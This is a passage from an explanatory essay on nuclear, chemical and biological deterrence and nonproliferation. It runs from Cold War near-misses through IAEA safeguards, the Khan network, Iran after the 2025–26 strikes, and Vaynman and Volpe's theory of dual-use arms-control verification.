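Three incidents come up most often when people argue that luck helped prevent nuclear war. In one, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of it. Accounts by other Soviet officers differ on how close the captain came to firing.

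On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so if he had reported a real attack, it would not necessarily have led to war.

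In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket launched to study the northern lights and thought it might be an American missile fired from a submarine. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Russia and the United States had good relations at the time, which made a surprise attack hard to believe. Some Russian specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a response.

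The safeguards worked each time because individual people doubted what they were told and had a few minutes to think about it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that armed forces are now using AI to speed up decisions like these, and that officers under stress may trust a machine more than their own judgement.

Getting through 81 years without a nuclear war does not show that the risk was always low. If the risk were 3% a year, the chance of getting through that period without one would be about 8%. At 1% a year it would be 44%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%. The record therefore appears to be strong evidence against the 3% figure.

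People can estimate the risk of nuclear war from the years of peace only if they are alive to do it. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, anybody who looks back will see an unbroken peace, whether the risk was 3% or 0.1%. Some philosophers therefore argue that the peace is almost no evidence about the risk. Others reply that people are more likely to be alive to look back if the risk was low. The first argument applies fully only to wars that leave no survivors. Many people would have survived a single strike on one city or a nuclear war confined to South Asia, and neither has happened since 1945. The peace is therefore decent evidence about the risk of smaller nuclear wars, but weaker evidence about the risk of the largest one.

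### India, Pakistan and the end of arms limits

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days the two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles, and India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

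Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, but doesn't say which. India's air force denied hitting the Kirana Hills, which many people associate with Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. If Pakistani commanders had believed that India was trying to destroy their weapons, they would have faced the use-them-or-lose-them problem that Schelling and Jervis described.

The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998, but also finds that India raised the intensity in each crisis from 2016 to 2025. In 2016 Indian soldiers raided across the line that divides Kashmir. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 India hit air bases deep inside the country. Perkovich's 2017 claim that Pakistan's arsenal deterred major punitive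 operations in its heartland now looks too confident. Both governments stopped short of an invasion, but each crisis gave India some reason to think it could go a little further next time, and neither side can know in advance where the limit is.

The two largest arsenals no longer have agreed limits either. The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the American government had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty ended. Losing the limits doesn't immediately threaten either country's ability to retaliate, which depends more on submarines and mobile missiles than on warhead totals. But each side now has less information about the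 other, which leaves more room for the fears that make striking first attractive.

### Why nobody gassed the battlefields of Europe

When the Second World War began, most governments expected gas attacks. Britain issued tens of millions of masks to civilians, and the main powers built up large stocks of chemical weapons. Germany had also discovered nerve agents, which the Allies did not have. Yet neither side adopted gas as a battlefield weapon in Europe, even as Germany was losing.

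Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint better than moral scruples, which can't have been the reason, since the same government murdered millions of people, many of them with poison gas. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that if Germany gassed Soviet troops, Britain would use gas against German cities. German experts also told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents of their own. They were wrong, but deterrence depends more on what an attacker believes than on whether the belief is true.

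The threat of retaliation restrained both sides. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would reply in kind. Keeping chemical weapons close at hand for retaliation was also dangerous. In December 1943 German aircraft sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was carrying mustard gas in case Germany used chemical weapons first, and more than 80 servicemen died from exposure to it.

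Deterrence did not protect countries that could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used chemical weapons in China. The contrast with countries that could retaliate is better evidence for deterrence than anything in the nuclear record, because gas was available in every case and its use varied with the victim's ability to retaliate. Deterrence was not the only reason for restraint, however. Gas was also awkward for armies on the move, and the German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from it.

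### Syria after the red line

In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. A year later, government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to about 1,400. Obama prepared to strike but first asked Congress for approval, which he was not certain to get. Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

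The threat of military action succeeded in getting the chemicals removed without being carried out, but it didn't end the attacks. By 2014 government helicopters were dropping chlorine, which Syria could keep for civilian use. In April 2017 the air force used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people, so the government had either hidden some sarin or made more. President Donald Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at the air base involved, but Syrian aircraft were using it again within days. A year later a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma. In response, the United States, Britain and France destroyed three sites linked to the chemical programme.

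The Syrian government had good reason to take the risk. It was fighting for survival, and the day after the attack the rebels in Douma agreed to leave. The punishment was small by comparison and far from certain, since it depended on who was US president and on how many people died. Smaller chlorine attacks mostly went unpunished, another case of the salami problem, because each was too small to justify a war. Blame also took time to establish, and international inspectors did not formally conclude that the Syrian air force was responsible for Douma until January 2023.

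Large chemical attacks in Syria stopped after the 2018 strikes. By then the government had won back most of the territory where it had been using gas, so it is hard to tell how much the strikes contributed.

### Why disease is harder to deter

After a gas attack, doctors and inspectors know within hours that something has happened. A germ takes days to make people ill, and the outbreak may look natural. Even when it is obviously deliberate, finding the culprit can take years. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI spent a long time investigating the wrong scientist, who later won a settlement from the government. The FBI did not publicly identify another scientist, Bruce Ivins, as its suspect until 2008. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him.

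Governments are also often wrong about who has biological weapons. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, cites a study of the 44 countries that have been suspected of pursuing them since 1915. The study concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. A government that retaliated on suspicion alone could easily punish an innocent country.

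Denial can fail because a vaccine has to exist before the attack, and an attacker can choose a disease for which there isn't one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a contributor to the collection, argues that relying on defences to discourage attackers could also backfire, because most countries' defences are weak and drawing attention to them may make biological weapons look more attractive. She would rather emphasise how much a weapons programme costs and how little it is likely to deliver.

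Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in the same collection that a germ altered to cause a pandemic is useless to a state, because the state could not keep it from infecting its own people. That risk ought to deter governments even without a threat from outside. But the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1970s and 1980s, so the risk evidently did not deter every government. Soviet planners may have thought that vaccination would protect their own side, or that the weapon would be used only on another continent.

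Deterrence will not work on someone who wants a pandemic. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane therefore recommend different approaches for states and small groups. They would influence governments by making weapons programmes easier to detect, trace and punish. Groups such as Aum Shinrikyo are much harder to influence, but they have less money and fewer trained people, so Yassif and her co-authors would concentrate on denying them the necessary materials, equipment and expertise.

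## How have states kept nuclear weapons from spreading?

States have controlled the material needed to build nuclear bombs and persuaded most governments that a bomb isn't worth having. Controlling the material can delay a determined government for years, which gives other countries time to react. But it doesn't explain why so many countries that could have built a bomb never did.

### A government monopoly

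The United States began by controlling nuclear material at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore once it was mined. Researchers could borrow fissionable material, though never enough for a weapon, and the Commission had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety rules.

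The Act also removed most of the commercial reward for invention. Nobody could patent a discovery that was useful only for atomic weapons or for making their material. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and compensated their owners. Anyone who made a discovery useful for these purposes had to report it to the Commission, usually within 60 days.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed on such information to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act even barred officials from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This shut out Britain, whose scientists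 had helped build the first bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb by less time than American officials had hoped. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that a 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies at Los Alamos, tested one only months after the report came out.

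### Who would disarm first?

Some American officials had expected the secrets to get out, and wanted to control uranium instead. The Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the dangerous plants and license countries to use atomic energy for safe purposes. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the report for a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. It is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who had asked for it.

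The board thought inspection alone would fail. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes its view that there was "no prospect for security" in a ban enforced only by "police-like methods". Inspectors would have to work out what each enrichment plant was for if every country could run its own. Allowing only the authority to run them would make any plant in national hands a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that the authority was also supposed to do leading research, because staff who only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger.

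President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up measures to enforce the ban afterwards.

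Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there.

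The Baruch Plan probably failed for reasons other than the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told Franklin Lindsay, Baruch's aide, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and Truman wouldn't give up American weapons without firm guarantees. Even a more generous offer would have faced both problems. Controlling the mines would also have become harder, because by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than the board had believed.

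### Opening the industry

Congress gave up part of the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954, but the state kept its monopoly on weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* explains that the Atomic Energy Act made commercial nuclear power possible for the first time and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. Companies could own reactors and use nuclear fuel, but according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, the government kept legal title to the fuel until Congress revised the law in 1964.

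American policy abroad changed at the same time. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian uses and check that countries kept such promises. It was much weaker than the international authority proposed in 1946, since it owned no mines and ran no enrichment plants. It relied instead on inspections, which Lilienthal's board had thought would not be enough on their own to keep countries from making weapons.

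### The bargain of 1968

The Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It forbids the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from helping anyone else to get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear material.

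In return, members without weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. The world total has since fallen to an estimated 12,241, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), but Wilfred Wan, who wrote its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, expects the number to start rising again. Countries without weapons have some reason to think the bargain is unfair to them.

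France and China didn't join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes at first refused to join. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence that marked a boundary but wouldn't have kept anyone out. The treaty now has about 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. A member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it would.

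### Counting the material

Safeguards can work because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to get. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a specialised plant and a lot of time. Plutonium has to come from a reactor, and a separate plant has to extract it from the used fuel. These plants are few and expensive, and inspectors can weigh the material they produce.

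A country first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants. The operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. The amount that should be in a plant is

opening stock + receipts − shipments

Inspectors compare a plant's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements. Suppose a plant started the year with 500 kg, received 300 kg and shipped 280 kg. It should have 520 kg, so if inspectors find only 510 kg, they need an explanation for the missing 10 kg.

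Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact, but at a very large plant even a good measurement can miss enough plutonium for a bomb. If 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through in a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the error could be 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA assumes a first bomb might take. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and doors and install cameras to record whether anyone moves material between visits.

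Inspectors can measure a random sample of containers and still be likely to detect missing nuclear material. Suppose a store has 100 sealed containers, the government has secretly emptied five, and inspectors choose 20 at random to measure. They have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the empty containers. A second such check some months later would raise the chance to about 90%.

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing nuclear material is cause for concern. This is roughly the amount with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for waste. Its inspection goals also depend on how much more work a government would need to do to use the material in a weapon.

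| Material | Significant quantity | Aim to detect a diversion within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These deadlines are meant to give "timely warning". Inspectors can't stop a government from taking its own material, but they can tell other countries while there is still time to respond, and a government that expects to be caught early may not try. Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high, because a skilled designer would need less. The one-month goal also leaves little margin, since a government that had prepared everything else in advance could build a weapon quickly once it had the material.

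The larger weakness was that inspectors mostly looked where governments told them to. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member under safeguards, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that adopt it to supply more information and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Adoption is voluntary, and Robichaud counts 140 states where the protocol is in force.

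### Controlling exports

A government can evade inspectors by secretly building an undeclared plant, but it will usually need foreign equipment. In 1974 a group of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards on them. That same year, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They included France, which hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

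The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, so each government has to write them into its export laws and enforce them, even when a sale would earn one of its companies a lot of money. The guidelines originally left out many dual-use goods. The group added a separate list of such equipment in 1992, after Iraq had bought ordinary-looking industrial machinery from Western firms throughout the 1980s.

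### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around these controls and made a business of it. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan with designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, and the names of companies that supplied the parts. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme and bought much of what it needed from European firms.

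From about 1987, Khan and his associates sold the same technology to other governments. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts, and North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant, and also got designs for a warhead. Most estimates of the Libyan deal's value are around $100 million. The network also made an offer to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

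Many of the suppliers were ordinary businesses. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, which its managers said they had thought were for the oil and gas industry. Trading companies in Dubai hid where shipments were going, and engineers in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa did some of the specialised work, so no single country's export officials could see the whole order.

Intelligence agencies eventually broke up the network. The CIA had recruited at least one member of the network, and in October 2003 American and British officials had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts for Libya. Libya, which was already in secret talks with both governments, gave up its programme two months later and handed over its documents. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under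 house arrest for several years. In April the UN Security Council required every country to pass laws against this kind of trade.

There was therefore a market in nuclear weapons technology, but it was illegal and had few of the safety benefits of a lawful market. It was also small. The network is known to have supplied only three foreign governments in more than 15 years, and it sold no finished bombs.

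Robichaud thinks the export controls worked surprisingly well against Khan. That is true of Libya, which paid for the technology but never had a working enrichment plant. It is less true of Iran, whose enrichment programme grew from the designs it bought. The controls made the technology slow and expensive to get, but Khan, the main seller, went undetected for years.

### Alliances and sanctions

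A government that feels safe has less reason to try to buy the means to make nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend many of its allies in Europe and Asia, and expected them to do without nuclear weapons of their own. The Soviet Union gave its allies in Eastern Europe little choice but to do without them. In South Korea, for example, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops. American officials warned that the programme would endanger the alliance and the financing of South Korea's reactors, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium.

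Neighbours can also reassure one another. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually agreed not to have nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which each had a secretive nuclear programme, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants.

The threat of sanctions may have kept some countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, although sanctions didn't stop Pakistan or North Korea. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions look less effective than they are when the countries they deterred aren't counted. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries that imported certain nuclear technology without safeguards. Miller studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after those laws, countries that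 depended heavily on the United States became less likely to pursue a bomb. Only governments with little to lose still tried, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can understate how well sanctions prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 17 decide against it because they fear sanctions. The other three go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and none gives in. The count would show three failures in three cases and leave out the 17 governments that the threat of sanctions deterred.

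Miller's explanation fits the pattern well, but many countries also joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in the 1970s, and exporters tightened their rules. So it's hard to know how many governments were afraid of sanctions in particular. The threat of sanctions also depends on American priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then resumed it when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

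### Bombing nuclear plants

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, shortly before Iraq was due to start it up. The attack destroyed the reactor, which could have made plutonium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan. In response to the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a much larger secret programme based on enriched uranium. The 1991 war interrupted it, and inspectors then dismantled what was left.

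Supporters of the strike on Osirak reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They may be right that the reactor would have given Iraq one sooner, though it was under safeguards and French technicians were working there. Israel also bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. A strike can evidently end a programme, but Iraq's response shows that it can also lead a state to pursue a larger one that is harder to detect.

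Iran's programme was much further along when Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, in a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has likewise estimated that it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

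The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). But Iran hasn't told inspectors what happened to the uranium. It suspended cooperation with them in late June 2025, and by November they had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). In late February 2026 American and Israeli strikes began a new war, and all inspections stopped. Inspections resumed in June at the Bushehr power station. That month the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the material at the bombed sites, meaning that it can no longer trace where the material has been.

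Inspectors know even less about a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In a confidential report from November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA says it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. By then inspectors had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA aims to detect any diversion within one month.

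In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any response. In 1946 Baruch had wanted to remove the veto to prevent this kind of deadlock. The UN's earlier sanctions on Iran, suspended under a 2015 deal, had been back in force since September 2025 but had not got the inspectors in.

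Iran blames the American and Israeli strikes for the loss of access. Its foreign ministry told state television that the alleged violations stemmed from the strikes, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports, and its ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was impossible. The European Union replies in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that a country can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to returning.

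The European Union is right about Iran's obligations, but a government that expects more air strikes has a strong reason not to reveal where its uranium is, because its enemies could use the information to choose targets. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, probably by a long way, but also made it much harder to know what Iran is doing with the uranium it had already enriched.

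### Does civilian nuclear trade spread weapons?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty encourages countries to share civilian nuclear technology, which may also help some of them build bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train scientists and supply equipment, so a bomb seems cheaper and more achievable when a crisis comes.

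India fits this account, since a Canadian reactor produced the plutonium for its 1974 test. Summerscales also blames Atoms for Peace for the programmes in France and Pakistan. France is a doubtful example because its secret weapons research began only months after Eisenhower announced the policy. Pakistan's enrichment programme relied more on designs Khan had stolen than on civilian aid.

Miller reached a different result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000 than countries without them. Miller accepts that these programmes give a country skills useful for building weapons, but argues that they also bring inspectors and foreign suppliers, who make a secret weapons programme easier to detect. A country that relies on imported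 fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions.

The two studies measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements for any kind of peaceful nuclear help, including research reactors and training, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. A country can receive a lot of help without building a power station. Governments that secretly want a bomb may also seek more civilian help, which Fuhrmann tried to account for.

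The type of technology probably matters more than the amount of trade. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if another state had given them sensitive help, such as a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel is a much smaller risk, especially if the supplier takes the used fuel back. Russia supplies Iran's Bushehr reactor this way, and Murphy reports that it was the only place in the country where inspectors worked in the quarter before November 2026.

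### Why only nine?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Robichaud, Kennedy drew on a secret Defense Department study that expected eight new nuclear states within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa got it later, and South Africa then dismantled its six weapons. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built nuclear weapons.

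The forecasters mostly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that so far "no country has resisted the temptation". This assumption was an easy mistake to make when only three countries had nuclear weapons. The forecasts may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted, since fear of a world with 25 nuclear states was one reason the superpowers negotiated the treaty.

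The controls explain only part of the gap between the forecasts and the nine states that have nuclear weapons. American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and the difficulty of getting the material delayed Iraq and Libya until other events ended their programmes. All four governments had decided to try to build a bomb, so a lack of interest can't explain why they have none.

But the controls were weak in the 1950s and 1960s, when many of the countries that worried Kennedy were deciding whether to build a bomb. Sweden seriously studied the idea for years but dropped it before the treaty came into force. Canada had the knowledge and reactors soon after the Second World War but decided against building a bomb. Today about two dozen countries keep some of the skills or equipment needed to build one. Robichaud concludes that most governments chose not to after weighing the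 benefits and drawbacks, and the timing of the early decisions supports him.

Robichaud thinks that a worldwide norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than security guarantees or sanctions. The evidence for this is weaker, because many countries that respect the norm also have a powerful ally or no dangerous neighbour. The next few years may help separate these explanations. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that the war in Ukraine has led some states to reconsider whether they need their own nuclear weapons, and that Saudi Arabia has signed a defence pact with Pakistan that both countries say covers "all military means". If governments seek a bomb or a new protector as soon as they doubt their current one, their restraint probably depended more on protection than on the norm.

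## What changes when a weapon shares its materials with a civilian industry?

Cheating becomes harder to detect. Inspectors have to look closely to tell a weapons plant from an ordinary one, and a close inspection can reveal a company's or a country's secrets. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because few factories handle plutonium or enriched uranium, while chemical plants and biological laboratories are far more common. Governments still agreed on inspections for chemical weapons, but they have never agreed on any for biological weapons.

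### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difficulty to two properties of a technology. Its distinguishability determines how closely inspectors need to look to tell a weapon from a civilian product. Its integration, or how widely a country uses it, determines how much else inspectors will learn in the process.

A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has heavy armour and large guns. Shipyards build the two differently, and nobody can quickly convert one into the other. The great powers could therefore limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 without sending inspectors to one another's shipyards. But a vaccine maker and a weapons programme can use the same microbes and equipment, so a photograph of a building proves very little about which one is inside.

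When a weapon is integrated with a civilian industry, inspections can expose unrelated secrets. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't building armed drones might also see a new power system that competitors would like to copy, or work out how many military drones the country could build in a war. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals much less about anything beyond the country's nuclear work. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear technology, but they didn't mention any danger to the rest of their country's defences.

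A made-up example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a government has hidden one weapons plant among civilian ones, and inspectors have to enter every plant that looks suspicious from outside. If there are 20 civilian plants and half look suspicious, the inspectors will enter 10 of them. If there are 2,000 and half look suspicious, they will enter 1,000, and every owner will have secrets to protect. But if only one in 1,000 looks suspicious, they will enter about two of the 2,000.

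Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties into four possibilities.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian uses | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles to an agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Inspectors have to go inside, but see little that matters elsewhere. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Governments watch from a distance or restrict inspections. Example: warships | The "dead zone": inspectors have to go inside, and see too much. Example: drones since 2006 |

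### How well the theory fits

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to computer attacks. They counted five twice because those technologies changed so much, which makes 29 episodes. Sixteen of these belong with warships, six with nuclear technology, only two with long-range rockets, and five in the dead zone.

| Dead-zone technology | What governments agreed |
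|---|---|
| Biological weapons since 1953 | A treaty without verification |
| Computer attacks since 1969 | Nothing, though they considered it |
| Drones since 2006 | Nothing, though they considered it |
| Space technology since 1970 | Nothing, though they considered it |
| Motor vehicles since 1885 | Nothing |

Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons show how a technology's peaceful uses can complicate arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could pose an unacceptable risk by revealing too much about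 other American activities in space.

Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and missiles. American satellites could photograph the sites, but analysts had trouble telling which rockets were weapons. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known launch centres, while the armed forces had moved their missiles into underground silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first missile limits in 1972.

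By 1972, the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles, which gave both sides more reason to negotiate, and American satellites took better pictures. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed analysts' ability to tell the rockets apart to physical differences between them rather than to better satellites. That is good evidence that the technology mattered. It can't show that the talks would have succeeded without the political changes, and Vaynman and Volpe don't say they would have. They deliberately set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology.

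Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, and five as neutral. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they scored both the technologies and the strength of the support themselves. They also counted motor vehicles as strong support, although their table records no attempt to negotiate limits on them, so the case is little evidence of why treaties fail.

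A bigger problem is that Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical and biological weapons the same way but classify them differently. They say both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and that the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they put biological weapons since 1953 in the dead zone and group chemical weapons with nuclear technology, on the grounds that armies use chemical weapons for only a few tasks. By their own scores, the same is true of biological weapons. If chemical weapons belonged in the dead zone too, it would contain a treaty with some of the most thorough inspections ever agreed. So the theory explains why both weapons are hard to control, but not why governments succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones.

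### Inspecting the chemical industry

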